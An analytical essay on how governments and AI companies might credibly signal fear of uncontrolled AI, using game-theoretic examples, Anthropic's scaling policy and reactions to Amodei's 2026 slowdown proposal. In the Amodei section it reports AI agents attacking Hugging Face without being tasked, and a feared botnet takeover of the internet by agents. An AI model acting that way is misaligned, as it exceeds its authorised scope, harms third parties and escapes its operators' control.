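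Patell and Guest write that a rival verifying an adversary's AI must check that known systems comply and that no secret ones exist, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the whole country. Foreign inspectors with that much access could learn how the leader builds its models. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a one-page summary of the 2023 study, lists this tension between transparency and security among the drawbacks of costly signals. It could be the largest drawback for a leader trying to limit diffusion, because what the inspectors learned would help the follower catch up faster.

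### Why money cannot prove restraint

Patell and Guest use the four kinds of cost to study a promise not to use a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to impose one's will on every rival indefinitely. In their model, state A is about to obtain such an advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack first without knowing whether A is restrained or aggressive.

Suppose, for illustration, that war would cost each side 10. An aggressive A would gain 50 by using its advantage, and a restrained A would gain nothing. B would lose 100 if A used that advantage. Now suppose B will go to war unless A spends a large sum to prove its restraint. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid war and also get to use its advantage. The aggressive A would therefore pay any sum that the restrained A would.

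This is the opposite of Sally's case, where the able applicant was willing to pay more than the less able one. Installment costs, which are spread over later years, fail for the same reason as sunk costs, since A bears them whether or not it attacks.

A penalty that A suffers only if it uses its advantage works better. If the penalty exceeds 50, even an aggressive A will leave the advantage unused. Both kinds of A would accept the penalty to avoid being attacked, so B still doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. A deposit that A loses by attacking has the same effect.

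Patell and Guest find that these penalties can reveal whether A is aggressive only under an unusual condition. An aggressive A would have to fear leaving its advantage unused more than it fears war, perhaps because its rival might catch up. In this example, the penalty would also have to be at least 60, so that an aggressive A would prefer an immediate war to accepting it.

Even a conditional penalty may fail, for two reasons. One is the *power shift problem*. B must judge the penalty by how much it will matter to A once A has its advantage. A fine that hurts today may be trivial by then, and a state that dominates the world may not care what other governments think of it. The other is the *type shift problem*, in which a restrained government becomes aggressive. Suppose B loses 100 if this happens and 10 if it attacks. If the probability of the shift is *s*, B's expected loss from not attacking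 is 100*s*, so it will hold off only if *s* is below 10 percent.

The type shift problem, in which a restrained government later turns aggressive, is less serious for penalties than for signals of good character. A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government should still work after such a change, but a signal of good character only reveals who is in power today.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when B is unsure about the technology. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that A will get one if it is, and a 30 percent chance that A would then use it. B's estimate of the overall risk is 7.5 percent, too low for it to attack even without a signal. A little reassurance may be enough to keep that estimate below B's threshold for attacking.

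### A slowdown spends the prize itself

In one respect, a slowdown should succeed where money fails, a possibility Patell and Guest do not consider. A larger prize makes an aggressive state willing to pay more to fool its rival, but it also means the state loses more with each month of delay.

In the worked example, winning is worth 100, deception is worth 10, and a required payment of 15 would deter an unafraid state from copying the signal. If everything at stake becomes ten times as valuable, deception is worth 100 and the unafraid state will pay the 15. It will still copy a slowdown for only 5.3 months, because it now loses 19 for each month of delay instead of 1.9. A government that wants its signal to stay credible despite the power shift problem should therefore give up some of its chance of winning rather than spend money.

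The type shift problem is also milder. A rival that wrongly trusts a state with a decisive advantage may lose everything. A rival that slows down because a fearful government has done so, and then sees a new government resume, loses some months. If the harm from misplaced trust is 20 rather than 100, and the harm from distrust stays at 10, the rival can tolerate a 50 percent chance of a change of heart instead of 10 percent. This holds only while the state that resumes is not far enough ahead to finish before the rival recovers.

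Patell and Guest's pessimism does apply when the sender is trying to avoid an attack. Suppose both kinds of state have an 80 percent chance of winning, and an attack on their data centres would reduce it to zero. If each month of slowing down lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, either state would accept up to 40 months to prevent the attack, far longer than any leader could safely stop. The unafraid state loses more from each month of delay, but it would also lose more from the attack, and the two differences cancel out. A slowdown adopted under threat of sabotage is therefore almost no evidence of fear, whereas the same slowdown adopted under no threat could be strong evidence.

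### Chips in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds an asset until its owner has met some condition. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest describe the idea as speculative and well outside normal national security policy.

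The same arrangement could back a limit on development. When deception is worth 30 in the worked example, an unafraid state would keep up the pretence for 15.8 months, so no safe slowdown could convince a rival. If that state also had to forfeit chips it valued at 15 when it resumed racing, deception would gain it only 15, and it would give up after 7.9 months. A fearful state that meant to keep its word would expect to get its chips back, so it would lose little by depositing them. Slowdowns of 7.9 to 12 months would then be both safe and convincing.

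Patell and Guest point out three difficulties, and each matters here:

- The host must decide when to return the chips. If it returned them after 12 months, an unafraid state could slow down for the whole period at a cost of 22.8, take its chips back and then collect the 30. The host would have to keep them for as long as the rival was holding back in return.
- The deposit must be large enough to matter without being too large for any government to accept. Chips have an advantage over money, because a state that loses them also loses some of its chance of winning, and that loss grows with the prize. But they age quickly, so the owner would have to keep replacing them.
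- A powerful state might take the chips back by force. The host could respond by destroying them at the first sign of trouble, which requires a host willing to do this to a great power.

A fourth difficulty arises only with a slowdown. If the rival cheats, the fearful state needs to resume, but resuming would forfeit chips when it needed them most. To prevent this, the host would have to release the chips if the rival raced, and somebody would have to decide whether the rival was racing.

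Patell and Guest cite a partial precedent, the 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Any participant in the nuclear deal could report serious violations, and UN sanctions would resume automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar rule could return the chips automatically after a complaint. But an unafraid state could make a false complaint to recover its deposit. If the host investigated before returning the chips, the rival would gain time.

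The rival could also try to pressure the host or steal from it. A leader that moved a large share of its chips abroad would be trusting the host to resist for years. Few countries are both independent enough to convince Beijing and strong enough to reassure Washington.

### Starting at home

Political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies are often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. Domestic policies can reveal a state's international intentions without opening it to exploitation, because their benefits and drawbacks depend less on what the rival does.

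Gorbachev's domestic reforms fit this argument. In December 1986 he let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and over the next year he relaxed censorship and allowed more Jews to emigrate. Western governments could do little to exploit a freer Soviet press. The reforms, which came before the missile treaty of December 1987, persuaded some of these governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, that he was serious about changing the country. His military concessions may have worked partly because the reforms had already made him easier to believe.

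The first payoff table shows why independence helps. Suppose a share *b* of a state's payoff is the same as if the rival were holding back, whatever the rival does, and the rest depends on the rival's choice. If a fearful state is certain that its rival will race, holding back is worth 2*b* − (1 − *b*), or 3*b* − 1, and racing is worth *b*, so it holds back whenever *b* is above one half. An unafraid state gets 2*b* − 1 by holding back and 2*b* by racing, so it always races. When enough of the payoff is independent of the rival, the two kinds of state behave differently even in deep mistrust, and the fearful state doesn't need to find a first step of exactly the right size.

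Most AI limits probably don't meet this condition. How much a state loses by capping compute depends heavily on its rival, because a leader that slows down loses its lead only if the follower keeps going. The benefit depends on the rival too, since a catastrophe in one country could reach the other. In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause by the leader alone makes catastrophe much less likely if the first country to finish removes the danger from both programmes, but only slightly less likely if the follower's programme runs to completion anyway. A government could therefore count most of the benefit as independent of the rival if it expected the first finisher to remove the danger, but almost none of it if it expected the follower's programme to continue.

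Some measures against AI accidents at home come closer. A fearful government could require manual backup controls for power grids and hospitals, or keep AI agents off its own networks. A rival would gain almost nothing from either. Quek discusses a Cold War equivalent, bomb shelters, which make war less damaging to the state that builds them and its threat to fight more believable. US Air Force general Carl Spaatz thought shelters for Soviet civilians could be among the most important signs of Moscow's intentions.

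A rival could infer from manual controls that a government expects something to go wrong with AI, but not whose AI it is worried about. A state that feared its rival's hackers but not its own AI would want the same controls. The controls also make racing safer, so a suspicious rival could see them as preparation for a race.

A domestic policy also has to reveal the preference that the other state is unsure about. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, the United States initially kept its distance from the new leader, Park Chung-hee, who had past Communist ties. Park suppressed Communists at home and pursued an economic programme, and President Kennedy received him in Washington that November. Park could take the first step alone because he wanted these policies anyway, and they showed the United States which side he was on.

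A government may likewise want AI limits for its own reasons, such as protecting jobs, controlling speech or winning an election. It could then adopt them safely without waiting for its rival, but the rival would learn little about whether the government fears losing control of AI. The most informative domestic limits would be narrow ones that make sense only to a government with that fear, such as a ban on companies using their most powerful models internally until the models pass containment tests. But such a ban would also slow research, so it would be less safe to adopt alone.

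### Limits that are easy to repeal

A limit that a government can lift quickly exposes it to less risk, but a rival will be less sure that the limit will last. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo because Congress must vote to repeal it, but an administration can still interpret it narrowly. Patell and Guest recall that in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution did not apply. A later administration could decide that some new method of improving models was not "training" and so fell outside a compute cap.

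American promises already suffer from this kind of doubt. Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* describes research by Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown, who found that polarisation undermines confidence in American commitments abroad, including nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power. Chinese limits raise a similar problem. No opposition party is likely to reverse them, but China's leaders could lift them without a public fight, and Washington might not find out for some time.

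A limit that a government can lift at any time proves something only after the government has kept to it. With the worked example's starting numbers, announcing a 12-month pause proves nothing on the first day, because an unafraid state could make the same announcement and resume the next week. An unafraid state would have given up the pause by 5.3 months, so a rival that waits that long before responding learns as much as it would from a binding promise. If the rival relaxes immediately, it may reward an unafraid state that has barely held back.

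If the fearful state waits until its rival is convinced, it uses up nearly half of its 12 months. An irreversible step could convince the rival sooner. For example, the state might scrap some of its chips, as the United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. But if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, scrapping a tenth of the chips slows research by only about 5 percent. Scrapping half slows it by about 29 percent, and the state could not recover the chips if the rival raced ahead.

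A limit that takes some time to reverse lies between these extremes. Suppose a government disperses its research teams and converts its training centres to serving customers, so that restarting takes three months. A state that was only pretending to be afraid would lose those three months too. If it were willing to lose 5.3 months in total, it would stop pretending after 2.3 months, so the rival could be convinced three months earlier. But the fearful state would have to begin restarting by the ninth month instead of the twelfth to stay ahead.

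The delay before restarting also gives a rival three months to cheat without facing a full response. If the leader is far ahead, that risk may be worth taking to get earlier proof. If its lead is short, a cap it can lift overnight would be safer, even though the rival would take longer to believe it.

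## What partial and conditional restraint still tells a rival

In the worked example, a slowdown either convinced the rival completely or gave it no information. The rival knew what the deception was worth to an unafraid state, so it knew that such a state would copy any slowdown shorter than 5.3 months and refuse a longer one. A real rival has to guess at that value, so it can learn something even from a slowdown that falls well short of proof.

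### How far a slowdown moves a rival's belief

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a government is fearful. It also thinks that 90 percent of fearful governments would slow down for four months, and that 50 percent of unafraid ones would too. Out of 100 such governments, 27 fearful ones and 35 unafraid ones would slow down. By Bayes' rule, a rival that sees a four-month slowdown should put the chance of fear at 27 in 62, or 44 percent. If the slowdown lasts eight months, and 90 percent of fearful governments but only 10 percent of unafraid ones would go that far, the chance rises to 27 in 34, or 79 percent.

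These rates are assumptions, but they fit the worked example. An unafraid government loses 1.9 for each month of slowing, so it loses 7.6 over four months and 15.2 over eight. The rival is in effect guessing that deception is worth more than 7.6 to half of unafraid governments and more than 15.2 to a tenth of them. The table shows what happens when the guesses change.

| Slowdown | Fearful governments that would do it | Unafraid governments that would do it | Belief in fear if it happens | Belief in fear if the government refuses |
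|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 8 months | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 8 months, more pretenders | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 8 months, fewer fearful governments can afford it | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a government with a short lead or a hostile legislature. Many frightened governments in that position would refuse an eight-month slowdown, so a refusal lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the government is frightened only from 30 to 22 percent.

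Rivals differ in how confident they must be that the other side will hold back before they do the same. With the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes, a fearful rival that expects other fearful governments to hold back does so itself once it thinks the other side is more likely than not to hold back, so 44 percent is too low and 79 percent is more than enough. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is 11 percent, and the same rival holds back before seeing any slowdown. With the stag-hunt payoffs built from Gan's formulas, the threshold is 83 percent, and even an eight-month slowdown would not be enough. An unafraid rival races under all three sets of payoffs.

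A government might try to make up for a short slowdown with a second modest signal. If that signal also had rates of 90 and 50 percent, and the two were independent, the rival's belief would rise from 44 to 58 percent. But the signals are unlikely to be independent, because an unafraid government that has decided to pretend will probably send both.

### Short slowdowns and weak threats

Fearon pointed out that a limited threat can suggest a bluff. For example, if 5 percent of determined states and 40 percent of bluffers would choose a limited threat, a rival that saw one should lower its estimate of the chance that the state is determined from 30 percent to about 5 percent. A short slowdown, however, need not suggest pretence.

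Suppose half of the fearful governments willing to slow down have leads too short to go beyond four months. Then 45 percent of all fearful governments end the slowdown at four months, and so do 40 percent of unafraid ones (the 50 percent that would slow down for four months, minus the 10 percent that would continue to eight). A rival that sees a government end its slowdown after four months should put the chance that the government is afraid at about 33 percent, slightly above its starting estimate. The table's 44 percent is the rival's estimate at the end of the fourth month, before it knows whether the slowdown will continue.

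If the rival thought every fearful government could safely hold back for eight months, it would take a return to full speed after four as near proof that the government was only pretending to be afraid. A government can reduce this risk by announcing in advance how long it will hold back and explaining why, perhaps by publishing its estimate of how soon the rival would catch up. The explanation would be weak evidence on its own, since an unafraid government could offer the same one, but the rival could compare the estimate with its own.

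### Offers to halt if the rival halts

A government can avoid exposure by offering to halt only if its rival halts too. If the rival refuses, the government has given up nothing.

A conditional offer to halt is weak evidence of fear because the state making it gives up nothing if the rival refuses. In the worked example, an unafraid state loses 15.2 from an eight-month halt, but if it sees only a 10 percent chance that the rival will accept, its expected loss is 1.5. Even a small benefit, such as other countries blaming the rival for refusing, would outweigh that. If being taken for a fearful state is worth 10, an unafraid state will make the offer unless the chance of acceptance exceeds 66 percent.

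The 15.2 is also too high, because it is based on the assumption that the rival keeps going. In a joint halt, neither side loses ground to the other. In Yoder and Haynes's payoff table, even an unafraid state prefers a joint halt to a race, although it would rather cheat than do either. So a rival that receives a conditional offer mostly learns of a preference that afraid and unafraid states share.

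A rival could learn more from a government's failure to propose a joint halt than from a proposal. Suppose 95 percent of fearful governments and 80 percent of unafraid ones would propose one. A rival that sees a 30 percent chance that a government is afraid should raise its estimate to 34 percent if it hears a proposal and lower it to 10 percent if it doesn't, because a frightened government has little reason to stay silent. A government that constantly warns about AI but never proposes terms therefore makes its warnings less believable.

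*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can stand firm, back down, find new allies, build up its arms or strike first. In this model, diplomatic statements can sometimes change an adversary's beliefs even when making them uses no resources. A state presumably would not lightly make a threat that might provoke a damaging reaction. An offer to halt AI development carries less of that risk, so a rival has less reason to take it seriously.

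According to Yoder, Trager also thinks words can be informative when two states bargain over two issues. One state can admit that it cares more about the first issue, giving up any chance of concessions on the second. Yoder thinks this works for bargaining but much less well for reassurance, where a hostile state wants to hide which issues motivate it. An offer of a joint AI halt could be informative in the same way if the government gave something up elsewhere by making it. For example, an American proposal that also offered to relax chip controls would be more informative than one that left them in place.

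A government can also begin a halt before the rival answers. Suppose it stops for two months unconditionally and promises six more if the rival joins. If the chance of acceptance is 10 percent, an unafraid state would expect to lose 3.8 in the first two months and 1.1 in the remaining six, for a total of 4.9. That is more than three times the expected loss from the purely conditional offer, but still less than the value of deception in the worked example. The fearful state is exposed for two months instead of eight.

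### Restraint in steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar for the Cold War in the early 1960s and called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". A state would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule, and invite the other side to reciprocate without demanding it. If the other side reciprocated, the next concession would be larger. The state would always keep enough weapons to retaliate.

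President Kennedy did something close to this in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. In August, the two superpowers and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The concession was small, because the United States had completed a large series of tests the year before and could continue testing underground.

Kydd's *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) finds that small first gestures can also overcome mistrust in a game with any number of players. This matters for AI because third countries and competing companies will also react to the leader's actions.

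In the worked example, splitting a sacrifice into steps makes it safer but no more convincing. A government divides an eight-month slowdown into four two-month steps, and after each one the rival gives a quarter of the response it would have given to the whole slowdown.

| | Fearful state | Unafraid state |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole slowdown | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Value of the rival's full response | 20 | 10 |
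| Cost of one step | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Value of one reply | 5 | 2.5 |

When the slowdown is divided into steps, a fearful state still gains from each step and an unafraid state still loses. The shortest convincing slowdown is still 5.3 months, but dividing it reduces the loss if the rival never responds. A fearful state that stops after one unanswered step loses 2.4 instead of 9.6.

The result depends on when the rival responds. If the rival gives its full response after the first step, an unafraid state loses 3.8, gains 10 and goes back to racing. If the rival gives nothing until the end, a fearful state has to take all four steps unanswered, and its exposure is the same as before. A sender that stops after one step has shown only that it would accept the losses from two months of restraint. It can prove more only by accepting greater losses, which it can bear only if the rival responds along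 the way. The sender also learns about the rival from those responses, which a single long halt would allow only at the end.

Separate short slowdowns add up to less if the state recovers in between, as a follower can by copying the leader.

### Limits with an expiry date

When a limit has an expiry date, the government has to decide each time it expires whether to renew it. The government can let the limit lapse without breaking a promise, and the rival knows how long it can exploit the limit.

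In the summer of 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and he invited the United States to join. Washington refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and that nobody could verify the halt. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he allowed American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after almost 19 months in which the United States had kept testing.

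The first five months of Moscow's testing pause could easily have been propaganda, since a country that has just finished its tests gives up little by pausing. The extensions were better evidence of sincerity because Moscow was giving up more as the pause went on, and the United States was giving nothing in return. But Moscow could wait because it had thousands of warheads, and American tests did not threaten to make them useless. A state that halted AI development would have less time to wait for a reply.

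The same logic applies to a renewable limit on AI. With three-month terms, an unafraid state that values deception at 10 would accept the first term, losing 5.7, but would not complete a second, because its total loss would reach 11.4. A rival should therefore give little weight to the announcement and a lot to the renewal. The drawback is that an unafraid state can leave at the end of the first term without embarrassment, whereas breaking an open-ended promise might do it some harm at home.

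### Joint restraint with monitoring

If both sides halt, neither loses ground unless the other cheats. Gan works out how much monitoring a joint pause needs, using the same prisoner's-dilemma payoffs as before.

If the threat of snap-back is credible, a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. If monitoring produces an average of *m* findings a month against a cheat, and the other side has *w* months to respond, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this to reach 32 percent, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, that means at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

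The second condition is that both countries must be willing to take part. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

Gan assumes that each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, even though neither is training stronger models. The later a follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up with the paused leader.

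| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Would both accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The monitoring bill reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay them. The capability gap between the countries has not changed, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem.

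Gan's date moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change | Shortest workable window | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
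| The follower gets 61 percent of its progress from diffusion, not 81 percent | 6.89 months | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 months | Never |

Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer. Gan's simulation suggests it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, a cut of that size lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring.

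The monitoring cost of 27 and the payoffs are illustrative choices, so these dates do not predict how long a treaty would last. The row for a follower that relies less on diffusion matters most, because China probably resembles that follower more than the baseline one. If so, a pause that looked workable for a year and a half might hold for only eight months. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a pause of five years.

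Monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that is unsure whether its rival calculates as Gan's model assumes might find these figures alarming.

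An expiry date can partly replace inspection. In Gan's model, the leader is exposed until it detects cheating and restarts, or until the pause ends. It keeps its lead if that period is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. A first term of just under 12 months would protect the leader even if it detected nothing. A term starting at month 12 would have to be shorter than 8.6 months, and one starting at month 24 shorter than 5.7 months. This works only if the leader can confirm at each renewal that the follower has not already advanced in secret, which may be easier than monitoring it continuously.

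### Paying for inspection as evidence of fear

Governments that trust their inspectors don't need to know whether a rival is afraid, because neither a fearful rival nor an unafraid one would gain by cheating. But the burden of inspection a government will accept is some indication of its fear. In Gan's payoffs, a country that puts the risk of a mutual race at 50 percent gains 1.8 from a joint pause, while one that puts it at 25 percent gains 1.05. If inspections reduced each country's payoff by 1.35, the first would sign and the second would refuse.

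The second would refuse even if it planned to cheat. Inspections at that price would have about a 45 percent chance of catching it in time, so signing and cheating would be worth 1.06 to it, compared with 1.45 from an open race. An offer to halt under expensive inspection is therefore much better evidence of fear than a simple offer to halt, even if the rival hasn't accepted either. But this holds only if the sender means it, and a government that expects a refusal can propose expensive inspections as easily as anything else.

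Gan's monitoring cost leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman, arms control scholars whom Gan cites, think this risk makes arms control agreements rare. A frightened government might refuse inspection because of it, so a refusal does not prove that the government is unafraid.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies face a similar dilemma, and Anthropic has already retreated from a promise of restraint because of it. Since September 2023, the company has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set out the protections each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause.

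Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

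Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI able to automate or greatly accelerate research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

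The first promise applies when a delay would do the least harm to the company making it. A company that is far ahead can wait without losing its position, so an unafraid company could make the same promise. The second is a conditional offer to several rivals at once, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If each of five competitors independently had a 70 percent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about 17 percent of the time.

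The old pledge may have been weaker than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Observers who took the pledge at face value now have a reason to discount the next one, from Anthropic or anyone else, and to read its revision clause first.

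Anthropic later softened the change a little. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says it would "strongly consider" doing so. That leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment, so a competitor can't tell in advance what it will decide.

No competitor had exploited a pause when Anthropic changed its policy. The company wrote that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The case is therefore evidence that expecting rivals to exploit restraint can end it before any rival does. It is weaker evidence that a rival would exploit a pause, and a nonbinding policy also suits a company that wants to keep selling its best models. A government has an advantage over Anthropic because it can restrain all its domestic companies at once and has to worry only about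 foreign rivals.

A government could adopt the rule about a significant lead. If its rival needed 12 months to catch up and it promised to halt until only six months remained, it would stop for six months. That is slightly longer than the 5.3 months an unafraid state would copy in the worked example. But if deception were worth 30, an unafraid state would copy a halt of up to 15.8 months, and six months would be far too short to convince anyone. The government would also be judging its own lead, so when it resumed, its rival would have to work out whether the lead had shrunk or the government had become less afraid.

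## How proposals to slow American AI were read in 2026

The nearest thing to a real test of this dilemma came in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies said that AI was advancing too fast and asked for it to slow down. The test was only partial, because the proposals came from companies and no government appears to have adopted unilateral restraint. In early December, company leaders still wanted Congress to impose a binding American slowdown. But officials, investors and Chinese commentators had to judge whether the fear was real, and many of them gave their reasons.

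### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for it because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought slowing down could greatly reduce the danger, even if it gave safety researchers only another year or two.

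He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

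Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets outsiders watch Anthropic but doesn't slow it down. The second step requires Washington to waive antitrust rules so that competitors can talk. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compared to the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles.

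The essay also proposed ways to keep China behind. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei wants to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, and prevent the theft of models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei believes such measures could widen the American lead over three to five years. He says the democracies, acting alone, could slow down only as far as that lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise move ahead.

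These additions make a slowdown safer but less convincing. Suppose that in the worked example, the controls halve the damage from each month of slowing, from 2 percentage points to 1, and lengthen the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 15. An unafraid state now loses 0.95 points a month and will keep pretending to be afraid for 10.5 months instead of 5.3. The range in which a slowdown is both safe and convincing moves from 5.3–12 months to 10.5–15 months. Washington could slow down for longer, but it would have to do so for twice as long before Beijing had good reason to believe its fear was real.

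Leaders would want such controls whether or not they were frightened, and Anthropic has given observers some reason to suspect a motive other than fear. In a post about what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in computing power. A Chinese official who read both documents could easily conclude that the lead mattered more to Anthropic than the danger.

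When CBS News asked Amodei whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he called this "the toughest dilemma" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He also doubted that a joint speed limit was possible, because a country could gain a military advantage by pulling ahead. In January he had been more definite, telling an audience in Davos that the United States couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

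That change of mind is some evidence that the events of the summer frightened him. The evidence is weaker because by September Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Kumari, citing Reuters, reports that he stressed keeping the American lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that under a moratorium the United States would lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent, who had already said that China would not pause, wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create but also wanted the United States to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports Johnson's and Bessent's statements, citing Reuters.

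Beijing heard fear from American companies but confidence from the American government. The government's attitude matters more to a rival because only the government can bind every American developer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the split as a fearful industry facing fearless governments.

That description may go too far, since none of the three officials claimed that AI was safe. Johnson's argument, like Bessent's earlier remark, is about what China would do, and a terrified government might make the same argument if it expected China to keep racing. Still, Washington would have given up little by offering a joint halt, and a government desperate for one would probably have made the offer. Trump's reply should lower a rival's estimate of how frightened Washington is, though not to zero.

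Some advocates think Johnson is wrong about the danger of slowing. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its labs without necessarily needing an agreement with China. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had tentatively proposed doing this through domestic rules on when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei backs measures that include the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

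Alberto also thinks a slowdown need not threaten Western dominance, because China is too far behind. But arguments like these make a slowdown less convincing to Beijing.

### How the Chinese press read it

The Global Times article presents the companies' call to slow down and the officials' refusal as two versions of the same policy of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that fast-improving Chinese models have made American firms nervous, and that a leader struggling to keep its lead wants competitors to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

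Ma's first claim, about motive, has some support in Amodei's own essay, which promises to preserve the American lead. Ma's prediction was a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic's later conduct is mixed evidence. Li's explanation fits less well, because Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors in September and had no obvious failure to excuse.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more guarded. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and he called on all parties to develop AI jointly and openly.

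Public statements of this kind are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. If Beijing accepted that the fear was sincere, other governments could ask why it was not slowing down too. Dismissing the fear as a trick avoids that question and has no downside, so a Chinese government that was privately alarmed by Amodei's essay might have sponsored the same articles.

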